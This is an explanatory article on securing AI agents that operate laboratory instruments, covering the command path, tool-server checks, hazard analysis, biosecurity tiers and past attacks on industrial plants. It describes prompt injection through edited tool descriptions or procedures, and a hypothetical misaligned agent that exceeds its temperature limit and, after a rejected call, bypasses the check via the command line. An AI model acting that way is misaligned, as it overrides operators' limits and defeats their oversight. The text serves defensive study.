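# Cyber-physical security of AI agents that control laboratory equipment

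## How an AI agent's command reaches a laboratory machine

Cyber-physical security protects systems in which software moves, heats or otherwise acts on physical things. An intrusion or error in such a system can break machines and injure people as well as expose data. Laboratories are now a distinct case because some let an AI agent operate the equipment. An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that plans a task and carries it out by calling tools. In a laboratory, these tools operate liquid handlers, robot arms, microscopes, lasers and reactors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of the field (King, 2026), points out that this raises the standard of reliability, because a false statement from a model is undesirable, but an incorrect command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

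The command path is the chain of software and hardware between the agent and the part that moves or heats. Engineers call the computers and networks that control physical processes operational technology, to distinguish them from office information technology. A laboratory's attack surface is all the points where an outsider, an insider or misleading data could influence what the equipment does, and most of those points lie along the command path. To see where they are, suppose a scientist types a harmless command, "heat the sample to 60 °C".

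### From a typed sentence to a warm sample

An agent has usually read other text before a user's request arrives. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) describe an agent they built into the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), a program for running automated laboratories. Their software adds a description of the laboratory before each request, listing the devices, the tasks they can do and the parameters each task accepts. The agent uses the description and the request to write a tool call, a short structured message that might look like `set_temperature(device="heater_1", value=60, unit="C")`.

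The scientist could have mistyped the number, or the error could be in the device description, stored procedure or journal article that the agent consulted. An attacker who can edit any of these sources can also insert text that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. The model's training is the only check on the number at this first step, and it is a weak one. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) reports that language models regularly produce well-formed calls with physically unreasonable values, such as a microscope stage tilt of 95° or a negative exposure time.

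**The tool server.** The call goes to a tool server, a program that lets the agent call equipment functions as tools. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Each MCP server publishes a catalogue of its tools. *Seismology modeling agent* (2025), a paper on software for geophysicists, describes each entry as containing a name, a description, the tool's required inputs and its output format. The agent learns what the heater does from this text, so anyone who can edit the text can change how the agent uses the heater.

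A tool server can forward an agent's calls without checking them, or it can test them first. The server that dos Reis and Dravid built for electron microscopes gives every tool a schema, which is a formal list of its arguments with their types, units and permitted ranges. For example, an exposure must last between 0.001 and 60 seconds, and a tilt must lie between −80° and +80°. The server tests each call against the schema before it contacts the microscope software. If a value fails, the agent gets an error naming the invalid field, and it cannot change the result by arguing for the value. This is one kind of command check, which is software that tests each proposed command against rules or a simulation before the command reaches the equipment.

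The schema might allow the heater any temperature from 4 to 95 °C, so a command for 60 °C would pass. But the range describes the heater, not the sample. Heating to 60 °C would denature many proteins and might burst a sealed vial of volatile solvent. dos Reis and Dravid call their method "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety" and write that it does not replace hardware interlocks, operator approval or facility policy. All 120 of their hardware-independent tests passed against a simulated microscope. This is good evidence that the checking logic works as written, but it doesn't show how the method performs on a real instrument.

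In a laboratory with several instruments, the command next goes to a scheduler, which queues jobs and coordinates the machines. The scheduler is part of a wider layer of software called middleware. It receives the heating step as one task in a longer procedure. EOS, for example, checks that the devices in the procedure exist, that no task ends up waiting for itself, and that every parameter has the right unit and an allowed value. It returns all the errors together, and the agent corrects them and tries again. EOS then requires the user's explicit approval for any operation that changes something, including the heating step. Tools that only read information run automatically.

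These checks are more thorough than a range test but still leave gaps. In 65 trials on a simulated colour-mixing laboratory, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the agent produced a correct procedure on the first attempt 97% of the time. In one of the two failures, the procedure left out a task at the start, so the laboratory would have mixed colours without first fetching a beaker. A procedure with a missing task can still contain only acceptable numbers.

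Anyone with write access to the scheduler's procedures or queue can change the command here. A change made at this level or below is hard to investigate because the agent's own record will still show a request for 60 °C. The group with access may also be larger than it appears, because the EOS tool server accepts agents from outside the EOS interface as well as the built-in one.

The order of these layers varies. In EOS, the tool server comes before the scheduler. The microscope server of dos Reis and Dravid passes valid calls directly to the software that communicates with the instrument. *NIMO Controller* (2026) describes a third arrangement, in which a central scheduler uses MCP to reach robots, planning software and data sources, some of which may be on remote machines. The paper explains that MCP was chosen because many agent frameworks already support it and because it runs on the old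 operating systems that laboratory equipment often requires. A check protects only the commands that pass through it, so securing a laboratory requires mapping the path that commands actually take there.

A driver translates the general command into the form that a particular device accepts. It then sends the result in a control protocol, the agreed format in which an instrument receives commands and returns readings. Common examples are SCPI, SiLA 2 and OPC UA, which differ a good deal in how well they authenticate the sender. Some instruments' manufacturers supply programming functions that load only inside the manufacturer's own application, so dos Reis and Dravid specify a small bridge program that passes messages into that application on the same computer.

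Translation errors can occur without an attack. For example, a heater may expect its temperature in tenths of a degree, so the correct driver sends 600 for 60 °C. If a technician replaces the heater with a model that expects whole degrees but keeps the old driver, the new heater will be told to reach 600 °C, even though every layer above the driver checked and approved 60 °C. King warns of this kind of fault, where software may compile a valid experimental design incorrectly for an instrument. Anyone who can install software on the instrument's computer could also change the command deliberately, and on some networks, so could anyone who can send the instrument a message.

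Firmware is the program stored inside the instrument. In a typical laboratory heater, it saves the target temperature, such as 60 °C, then compares the sensor's reading with that target many times a minute and raises or lowers the power in a feedback loop. It commonly also enforces an operating limit, which is a fixed bound on a physical quantity. For example, it might refuse any target above 100 °C, which would block a mistaken command for 600 °C. A service technician or a manufacturer's update can change the firmware and its limits, and so can an intruder who gains the same access.

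Below the firmware, there should be an interlock that software cannot override. An interlock is a hardware or controller-level block that prevents an action while a dangerous condition holds. On a heater, it may be a thermal cutout, a switch that breaks the power circuit when the metal gets too hot. Larger equipment may have a safety controller, a separate device whose only function is to bring the equipment to a safe state when a limit is passed. Both are valuable because they are independent of the equipment's ordinary control system. A cutout that relies on the heater's ordinary sensor, or a safety controller that accepts new settings over the laboratory network, is less independent and therefore offers less protection.

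Current heats the block, and the sample warms some time later. Meanwhile, a temperature reading travels back to the agent. The sensor produces a voltage, the firmware converts it to a temperature using a stored calibration, the driver attaches a unit, the scheduler logs the value, and the tool server returns it to the agent. The agent reads "60.0 °C" and moves on to the next step.

An attacker who can change a command at a given layer can usually change the reading there too. The agent does not observe the sample directly but receives a number that has passed through four or five pieces of software, and an attacker may control any of them. King argues that science suits AI well because nature does not set out to deceive the experimenter. That is true of the sample, but an attacker could still falsify the reading.

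Ordinary faults do similar damage. If the sensor slips out of its hole in the heating block, it measures the cooler air nearby, and the firmware keeps adding power, as designed. To the agent, the block seems slow to warm up. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems of automated biology, and a correct-looking temperature reveals none of these. The agent also reads the machine's reply as text, so error messages and sample labels are part of the attack surface, along with manuals and articles.

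### The Model Hardware Standard

Specialists have traditionally had to custom-build this chain for each new set of instruments. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* gives the usual time as weeks or months and offers a common driver design meant to cut it to hours or minutes. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Anthropic released it on 27 August 2026 as its first step into AI for physical equipment, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (2026). MHS works with AI models from any developer and any device that has a programming interface.

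The lowest layer of the design is a small set of primitives, basic commands that every device shares. "Read" covers requests such as "get temperature", and "write" covers requests such as "set temperature". The example command becomes a single write, followed by reads until the block reaches 60 °C. This division is convenient for defenders because it separates commands that can act on the world from commands that only observe it, much as EOS's approval rule does.

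An agent also needs facts that no programming interface contains, such as the weight of a robot arm. MHS drivers therefore carry tags in which users describe the device in ordinary language, either writing the text themselves or letting an agent interview them. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file listing what the device can measure, what a user can adjust and what safety limits will apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the speed and joint angles of a robot arm as examples of such limits. The file makes an unfamiliar device usable, but it also makes a casual description part of the control system. A wrong weight or a temperature limit that is too loose, even if entered in good faith, will affect every later plan. Anthropic's announcement does not specify which component enforces the limits in the file, so a laboratory that adopts the standard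 has to find that out for each device.

The standard also lets agents and devices find one another across a network without a custom translator, because every device presents itself in a common format. The same feature would presumably help an intruder on that network list the devices on it.

Agents can reach MHS devices through MCP, the command line (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) or code files, which are programs that chain many driver commands together. Code files exist because an agent's reasoning is slow. In one of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude repeatedly nudged a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it had worked out how the nudges moved the beam. It then wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser with no reasoning between steps.

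A tool server that inspects MCP calls does not inspect commands sent through the command line. When a script runs, a check at the agent level may detect only the request to run the file, not the hundreds of writes inside it. Limits meant to cover all three routes therefore have to be enforced at or below the point where the routes meet, in the driver, the firmware or the hardware.

MHS had not become an open standard by late November 2026. According to Anthropic's page on 20 November, it was still a research preview for selected laboratories and manufacturers, and the open-source release would follow once the company and its partners had built more safety evaluations. Tecan is already adding MHS support to its Fluent liquid handlers, and Universal Robots plans to add it to its robot arms. Anthropic says that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight; researchers at the biotechnology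 company Genentech had to steer Claude towards identifying errors from foaming samples as a physical problem rather than a software bug.

### How far practice has come

AI control of laboratory instruments is older than language models. King traces the first case to work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. King's own robots, Adam and Eve, later ran whole cycles of experiments in yeast genetics and drug screening. Eve set the pattern for what researchers now call a self-driving laboratory, in which the results of one round of experiments determine the next without human intervention. The use of language models began in 2023 with Coscientist, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan and carry out optimisations of cross-coupling reactions, which join carbon fragments.

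The scale has grown greatly since then. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a project that paired a later OpenAI model with an automated cloud laboratory, which runs experiments that remote customers submit through software. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months and cut the cost of the protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark. Running more experiments has not settled whether the results are reliable, because an agent can reach a wrong conclusion even when the machines carry out its commands correctly. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab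 in Berkeley, where an agent interprets results and proposes the next experiments, had to correct a 2023 paper on dozens of new materials after outside researchers questioned it.

AutoDNA, which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, shows the whole path in one system. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), a Chinese news report on the work, describes the architecture. Several specialised agents share the work of searching the literature, choosing reagents, designing experiments, writing instrument code, running the experiments and analysing the results, and they revise the plan as results come in. The designers divided each instrument's abilities into "atomic services", each with a description in ordinary language and a uniform code interface that tell the model what the device can do and how to call it. These descriptions are similar to the MHS reference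 file, and they also make descriptive text part of the control system. A scheduling layer checks programs, tracks the state of each instrument and allocates shared equipment.

The system can work with more than 20 kinds of equipment, according to InternetUA's *У Китаї створили лабораторію, якою керує штучний інтелект* (2026). In one demonstration, it found a cancer-related mutation in a DNA sample, and the result matched an earlier clinical test. In another, it encoded data in synthesised DNA, stored the DNA, then sequenced it and recovered the data without error. This took 11,382 hardware operations. At ten seconds each, a person would have needed almost 32 hours to approve them all, so the EOS rule of asking before every change would need to be changed for a run like this.

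People still did a lot of the work: they built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). The experiments involved only DNA and RNA, with no manipulation of cells or animals. This looks like level 3 on King's 0-to-5 scale of autonomy, where the system chooses and runs experiments but people set the objective, the available actions and the operational boundaries.

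AutoDNA also tests its agents' code in a simulation before the instruments execute it. Turner notes that this might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument, but it does not assess whether anyone should be doing the experiment. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected to the lack of human oversight: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, conceded much of this objection by replying that the laboratory would need additional guardrails, namely a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan with explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

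### Mistakes, compromised agents and misaligned agents

If the agent requests 90 °C from the heater when the scientist wanted 60 °C, the schema accepts the value because it is within the heater's range, and the sample is ruined. The request could have come about in three ways.

The agent may have made a mistake, for instance by taking the temperature from the wrong line of a written procedure. Repeated trials can estimate how often mistakes happen, as the 65 trials of EOS did. An agent that has only made a mistake will tend to read the error message, fix the value and continue.

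An agent is compromised when an attacker has changed its behaviour through its inputs, model, tools or credentials, for example by planting an instruction in a procedure the agent reads. The error rate from ordinary trials is then of little use to a defender, because the attacker can look for values that pass every check and wait for the run in which they do the most harm.

A misaligned agent pursues its task in ways its operators did not want or had ruled out, without an attacker directing it. If told to finish by noon, it might speed up the reaction by heating it above the 60 °C limit in its instructions. If the tool server rejected the call with an error message, a mistaken agent would correct its command, but a misaligned agent might try the command line instead, using valid credentials.

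The heater's log records all three cases the same way, as a valid request for 90 °C from an authorised program. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the text the agent read before the call, the record of its earlier attempts and an independent log from each layer below the agent.

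## Working out what physical harm is possible

If an agent requests 90 °C instead of 60 °C, the sample is ruined whatever the reason for the error. The cause matters for preventing the next incident, but the harm depends on the equipment, what is in it and who is nearby. A hazard assessment therefore starts with the worst things the equipment could do and works backwards to the commands that would cause them.

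Starting from likelihood works less well here. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick from the records of similar valves, but *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) points out that such estimates assume failures happen at random, which isn't true of software or people. It is even less true of attackers. A low error rate in ordinary use, like the one Angelopoulos and colleagues measured for EOS, also doesn't show how bad the rare errors could be.

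Research laboratories have been slow to work this way. After a 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University injured a graduate student, the US Chemical Safety Board asked the American Chemical Society to write a guide to hazard assessment (The Synergist, 2016). The board had found that safety plans did not always cover physical hazards, such as explosions, and that research laboratories had no comprehensive guidance on evaluating hazards (Jeskie, 2013, *Introducing the ACS Publication "Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories"*).

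### Methods for finding hazards

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured team brainstorming method that dates from the 1960s (*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, 2026). The team takes a procedure one step at a time, states what the step should do, and applies guide words such as "more", "less", "none" and "late". For each deviation, it records the possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. If the step is "stir at 60 °C for 20 minutes", "more" could mean an overheated plate and "none" could mean a stirrer that never starts. Kent State University's *Risk Assessment* describes a related method, structured what-if analysis, in which guide words such as "timing" and "amount" prompt questions that begin "What if…" or "How could…". A small team could probably cover one bench this way in an afternoon.

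HAZOP looks for departures from the intended design, so it can miss accidents in which every part works as intended. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers knew that unfolding its landing legs would produce false sensor signals, but they left this out of the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The replacement heater with the outdated driver is similar, since neither the heater nor the driver is broken.

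Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such accidents. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. They then diagram which people and programs command which equipment and what feedback they receive. Next, they ask when each command would create a hazard. Finally, they work out why a controller might give a hazardous command, or why the equipment might not carry out a safe one.

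Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* uses the example of a reactor that takes in a toxic catalyst and needs water cooling. The losses are economic damage and deaths from toxic exposure, and one hazard is a release of the toxic chemical. In such a reactor, the command "open the catalyst valve" might be safe only while cooling water is flowing, but a check on the valve setting alone would pass it either way.

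According to Leveson and Thomas, a command can be unsafe in four ways. For a hotplate run by an agent, these might be:

- The agent never sends a needed command, such as "off" at the end of a run.
- The agent sends a command in the wrong situation or with the wrong value, such as heating a sealed vessel.
- The command comes too early, too late or out of order, such as heating a flask before the solvent is in it.
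- The action stops too soon or lasts too long, such as holding 60 °C all night instead of for 20 minutes.

STPA suits agents well because it does not assume that commands will be followed or that feedback will be accurate. An arrow in the diagram means only that one part can send a command to another. The analysis can therefore cover misaligned agents and falsified readings. Analysts also keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work when needed. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft battery failures in 2013 in which the battery malfunction also cut power to the system meant to clear the smoke.

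Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Because they advocate the method, evidence from its users carries more weight. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented. The result is encouraging, but Google obtained it in hindsight and for online services rather than for machines that can injure people.

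HAZOP and STPA come from safety engineering, where usually nobody is trying to cause the accident. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes how Idaho National Laboratory developed the method of that name, CCE, to protect utilities from sabotage. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) sets out its four phases. A team chooses the events that the organisation could least tolerate, maps the systems behind them, plans each attack as an adversary would, and then tries to make the physical effect impossible through engineering. If the team can't do this, it uses the attack plan to decide what to monitor.

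CCE assumes that the attacker has every credential, understands the equipment and has plenty of resources. This is a reasonable assumption even for a university laboratory, because a compromised agent already holds valid credentials and may have read the equipment's manuals.

The industrial security specialist Dale Peterson (2021) found much to like in CCE but objects that it is not primarily a method for reducing consequences, which he had expected to be its core. The objection has some force for a small laboratory, which could spend months mapping systems before it changed anything. It would do better to go straight from the list of worst events to cheap physical changes, such as keeping less solvent on the bench, and save the detailed attack planning for events it cannot remove. A finished map is also useful to an attacker, so Freeman and colleagues tell organisations to restrict access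 to it. In a laboratory, that should include keeping the map out of the files the agent can read.

### Kinds of harm

**Overheating and fire.** Hotplates have a long accident record and can reach 500 °C, according to UC San Diego. The University of Delaware's *Incident* describes a researcher who meant to turn off a hotplate under an oil bath but turned it to high. The oil caught fire, which spread to a flask of solvent in the same fume hood, a ventilated enclosure for chemical work. A colleague who happened to be working late put the fire out. If an agent runs the laboratory overnight, there may be nobody there to put out a fire.

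Some hotplates overheat without anyone making a mistake. *Catching up with runaway hot plates* (2019) explains that the electronic switch feeding the heating element can fail and leave the power on. The plate then heats to its maximum, and neither the temperature control nor the heating switch can stop it. Staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory learned of this failure only after a fire. A list from North Dakota State University (2022) includes several Corning models on which "off" does not disconnect power from the heating element. For these models, a log entry that the agent turned the heating off is not evidence that the plate is cold. The laboratory needs a separate way to cut the power at the supply.

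Faulty sensors and wiring mistakes can also cause fires. Texas Tech University's *Safety Issues of Hotplate Heating Controls* describes how a faulty thermocouple (temperature sensor) made an oil bath overheat until its container broke and the oil ignited. After two hotplate incidents, the University of Chicago's *Hot Plate Lessons Learned* (2021) advised researchers to mark wires and tubes they could mix up and to always watch the initial heating. On a bench with several hotplates, swapping two sensor cables could make a controller heat one plate while reading the temperature of another.

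The University of Pennsylvania (2021) reports that a postdoctoral researcher left a combined heating and stirring plate to stir overnight in a cold room, and a few hours later the reservoir on it melted and caught fire. Either the electronics had failed or the researcher had not noticed that the heating was on. An agent that only needs to stir should have a tool that only stirs, and a plate that cannot heat would be safer still, because it rules out both causes.

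Mobile robots can make a fire worse because they carry flammable lithium batteries. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system built for this reason, which uses colour, depth and infrared cameras to check for fires, missing protective equipment and workers who may have had an accident.

**Collision and crushing.** A robot arm can strike a person, trap a hand against a bench or knock over a container. Far fewer of these incidents are publicly documented, and research on self-driving laboratories mostly describes risks rather than injuries. *PREVENT* (2025) notes that the distance and force sensors on mobile robots do not detect small chemical hazards in their path, such as vials, contaminated gloves and spills. A robot may also drop a vial without detecting it. *LabRobFail* (2026) sorts robot failures in chemical laboratories into five groups: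 perception, grasping, motion, logic and safety. These groups are a useful checklist, but the severity of a failure depends on what the robot is holding, since dropping a flask of acid is much more dangerous than dropping an empty beaker.

Automation also protects people. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) notes that enclosed liquid handlers, interlocks and sealed atmospheres reduce exposure to dangerous substances. However, people still have to set up and supervise the equipment, and they often have to intervene. Much of the remaining danger probably arises when someone opens an enclosure to load a sample or clear a jam, so an assessment should cover those moments as carefully as the automated run.

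Overpressure can burst a sealed container if its contents boil or give off gas. In a sample what-if table, Virginia Tech warns against closed containers and recommends a container with a pressure relief device. A mechanical relief valve works without software, so an agent cannot switch it off with a command. Virginia Tech also advises against leaving the reaction unattended, but agent-run laboratories will often be designed to run reactions with nobody present.

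**Laser light and radiation.** A powerful laser can damage an eye before the person blinks. An agent that aligns a laser has to move a live beam, and a wrong movement could send it off the optical table. X-ray sources and radioactive samples can cause injuries that appear only later. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of risks from scientific agents, treats radiological harm as a separate class, which includes exposure to radioactive material under automated control. The survey presents this as a possibility, not as something an agent has already caused.

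An agent could cause the release of a hazardous substance through a spill or a leak, or by making too much of it. Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, warn that a unit conversion error could cause an automated laboratory to produce a dangerous quantity of a toxin that it had a legitimate reason to make. Safety equipment sized for the intended amount might then be inadequate. The quantity depends partly on the reagents available, so stocking less of them limits the harm whatever instructions the agent sends.

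Fume hoods and similar enclosures protect people only while air flows the right way. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens use pressure differences between rooms to keep contaminated air in, and filtered cabinets to protect the person at the bench. Crawford, Bobrow and colleagues (2023), in *Cyberbiosecurity in high-containment laboratories*, explain that a building automation system often controls the ventilation, pressure, temperature and power, and sometimes the doors. An attacker who took control of this system might expose workers or the surrounding community to infection, or trap people inside. Even small airflow disturbances can weaken a cabinet's protection. Most cabinets in use have no internet connection, but at least one newer model connects to Wi-Fi for remote monitoring.

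In 2021, intruders at the University of Oxford's Division of Structural Biology showed that they could control pumps and pressure, and they disabled a pressure alarm. The site was not a high-containment laboratory, and Crawford and colleagues don't report any injuries. But the incident shows that an alarm is not an independent safeguard if intruders can reach both it and the equipment it monitors.

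An agent's experiments can depend on ventilation even if the agent has no tool to control it. A reaction that is safe in a working fume hood may fill the room with vapour if the fan stops. The assessment therefore has to include the building's controls, which often belong to a facilities department that does not know about the agent.

**False results can cause harm later.** Crawford and colleagues warn that corrupted data in a diagnostic laboratory could lead to misdiagnosis, wrong treatment and further spread of a disease. A false result may be worse than no result, especially if nobody notices the error. In a vaccine plant, corrupted quality-control data could let an ineffective or unsafe product through. An altered inventory might also lead a worker to handle a dangerous sample without the right protection. Crawford and colleagues found no public case of a cyberattack doing this in a high-containment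 laboratory, but mislabelled samples have endangered workers.

### A worked example for one bench

Suppose an agent runs a laboratory bench day and night. A robot arm moves flasks between a hotplate and a dosing device, which pumps measured amounts of liquid reagent. Some flasks contain flammable solvent. The team has found six hazardous commands and needs to decide which to work on first.

Freeman and colleagues give each event a score of 0 (none), 1 (low), 3 (medium) or 5 (high) on several criteria. They multiply each score by a weight, add the results and divide by the maximum possible total. In their example, a power plant lost its control system while engineers were bringing it into service, and a turbine ran down without lubricating oil. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million. The event scored 38 out of 70, or 54%.

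A laboratory should not copy the weights, because they reflect a power company's priorities. Area, duration and breadth of the attack each have a weight of 3, while safety has a weight of 2. Under these weights, an event that could kill someone but had no other effect would score only 10 out of 70, or 14%.

The table below uses different criteria and puts people first. The scores and weights are illustrative, and a real team would set its own.

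- **People on site (weight 3):** 1 means first aid, 3 means hospital treatment, and 5 means possible death or permanent injury.
- **Spread (weight 2):** 1 means the harm stays on the bench, 3 means it affects the room, and 5 means it goes further.
- **Results (weight 2):** 1 means a lost run, 3 means a wrong finding that others might build on, and 5 means a wrong result that affects a medical or safety decision.
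- **Equipment (weight 1):** 1 means less than a day of lost work, 3 means up to a month, and 5 means longer.

| Hazardous command | Worst plausible harm | People | Spread | Results | Equipment | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotplate keeps heating solvent after the run ends | Fire spreads through the building at night | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 32 (80%) |
| Hotplate heats a sealed vessel | Vessel bursts near someone | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 26 (65%) |
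| Dosing device adds reagent before the flask has cooled | Flask boils over and toxic vapour fills the room | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 24 (60%) |
| Arm lets go of a solvent flask beside the hotplate | Spill catches fire | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20 (50%) |
| Arm moves while someone is reaching onto the bench | Permanent injury to a hand | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18 (45%) |
| Dosing device delivers slightly too little every time | Unsafe product passes a quality test | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 (25%) |

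The dropped flask has a higher total than the crushed hand, although only the crushed hand has the top score for harm to people. The dosing error ranks last, but it could affect more people than any other event in the table, all of them outside the laboratory. A sensible rule is to act on any event with a 5 in any column and to use the totals only to decide the order of work.

The scores will also vary between people. Someone who loads the bench every day, for example, may know that people reach past the arm more often than the procedure suggests. Freeman and colleagues recommend discussing the outliers, recording the reasons and asking the organisation's decision-makers to confirm the list.

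For each row, the team can then ask what would prevent the harm if the agent were determined to cause it. For the hotplate, that might be an independent cutout on the power supply. The dosing error is harder to prevent because no interlock can detect a slightly wrong volume, but a separate balance that weighs each dose could catch it, provided the agent cannot change the balance's readings.

### What a laboratory could make under an attacker's control

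The bench assessment starts from the materials and equipment the laboratory uses. In biology, this can miss a facility that handles only harmless materials but has equipment that could make something dangerous. The Automated Laboratory Security Tier (AST) framework, published by Smith and colleagues in July 2026, classifies laboratories by their latent capability, meaning what they could produce if compromised. The main US biosafety rules, by contrast, are based on what laboratories knowingly handle.

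The framework assumes a full compromise, in which an attacker controls the experiments and enough of the computer systems to bypass every safeguard. The attacker might be a customer who places a malicious order, an insider, or someone who gains access through a cyberattack. Smith and colleagues based their work on a review of public documents and 19 interviews with 21 people between September and December 2025. Nine were experts in biosecurity and related fields, seven worked in the biotechnology industry, and five operated automated laboratories or worked in them as scientists.

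There are three tiers, the highest of which has two levels. Each includes the safeguards of those below it.

| Tier | Latent capability | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| AST-0 | No equipment for making, altering or growing organisms, viruses or genetic material | Standard practice only |
| AST-1 | Has such equipment, but no assessment has placed it in AST-2 | Basic customer identity checks, screening of ordered genetic sequences, an equipment inventory, no default passwords |
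| AST-2 Low | Could produce a serious biological agent or engineer proteins relevant to one | Thorough customer checks, screening of procedures and incoming materials, strict network access, staff background checks, outside audits and simulated attacks |
| AST-2 High | As AST-2 Low, with operations that make a compromise likelier or more harmful | Alerts shared between laboratories, checks on outgoing materials, isolated automation networks, two people for critical tasks |

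A laboratory moves towards the High level if it accepts customers' samples, ships biological materials, can produce large quantities or makes the harmful work easy to carry out. Smith and colleagues leave the exact thresholds to industry and regulators.

The High level would restrict how a laboratory uses agents because it calls for isolating laboratory information systems from the internet, and many agents rely on a model running on an AI company's servers. A facility at this level would need to run a model on its own computers or justify a tightly controlled connection. The framework was also written with human attackers in mind. Smith and colleagues argue that the controls would also work against an AI attacker because the controls protect the same routes in. This argument is less convincing for an agent that the laboratory has already given access. Such an agent resembles an insider,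 so the two-person rule is more relevant to it than customer checks are.

Smith and colleagues conclude that most current automated laboratories do not appear able to cause serious biological harm, even if fully compromised. This is plausible because setting up a complex new procedure still requires a lot of human work and hands-on knowledge, such as how to recognise subtle contamination. Many cloud laboratories also do routine analysis rather than biological engineering. Staff would probably notice an unfamiliar type of experiment, and an attacker may find a conventional laboratory easier to use. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, likewise argues that agents still struggle with hands-on laboratory work, ambiguous physical feedback and open-ended troubleshooting. It expresses more concern about well-funded groups that can combine agents with well-organised automated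 facilities.

But nobody has tested the conclusion. It rests on limited public information and on interviews that ended eleven months before the AutoDNA team published its system, and Smith and colleagues say it carries significant uncertainty. Some of the reassuring factors also weaken as automation improves, because these laboratories are built to reduce the human work that now makes misuse difficult and noticeable. The cost of buying laboratory time deters malicious customers but not an intruder or an insider.

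This uncertainty matters more because a facility that works with genetic material belongs in AST-1 until an assessment places it higher. A highly capable laboratory could therefore keep the lighter safeguards because nobody has examined it. Smith and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary self-assessment, which leaves the decision to the organisation that would have to pay for stronger security. They also acknowledge that the framework does not fully deal with attackers who divide work among several lower-tier laboratories.

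Equipment in a low tier can still be dangerous. If the bench in the worked example does only chemistry, it belongs in AST-0, which requires nothing beyond standard practice, but it could still burn down the building.

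## What attacks on industrial plants show

A hazard table records what a team thinks a bad command could do, and industrial plants provide real cases. Intruders have been interfering with centrifuges, circuit breakers and boilers since at least 2007. Commands follow a similar path in plants and laboratories. In a plant, operators watch the process through supervisory software, which passes their commands to industrial controllers. These rugged computers run valves and motors and send readings back.

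### Valid commands from the wrong sender

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They opened breakers, the switches that disconnect a line, at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). A US government alert, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), reports that they did this remotely with legitimate credentials. The intruders used the control software as an operator would, and the breakers worked as designed. Investigators also found malware in the companies' networks, and some early accounts blamed it for the outage, but SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) concluded that the malware could not have caused the outage by itself.

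Operators at one Ukrainian power distributor saw the cursor moving by itself but could not regain control, as the journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016. Power came back within several hours because the companies could still operate the equipment by hand. The intruders had also ruined devices that carry commands to the substations, so the companies were still running their networks under constraints two months later. SANS and E-ISAC rate the attack as minor for the country's grid as a whole, though probably critical for the companies.

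In a less elaborate attack on 7 April 2025, intruders opened a gate at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours, according to Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025). That comes to 7,200 cubic metres, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) attributes the breach to a weak password on the web page that controlled the valve. SecurityWeek reported that a video of the control panel, marked with the name of a pro-Russian group, appeared on Telegram that month.

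Nobody was hurt in Norway, largely because the owner eventually noticed the flow and the river had room for the extra water. The control system did little to prevent harm. A laboratory has the same kind of safety margin if it keeps little solvent or reagent at the bench.

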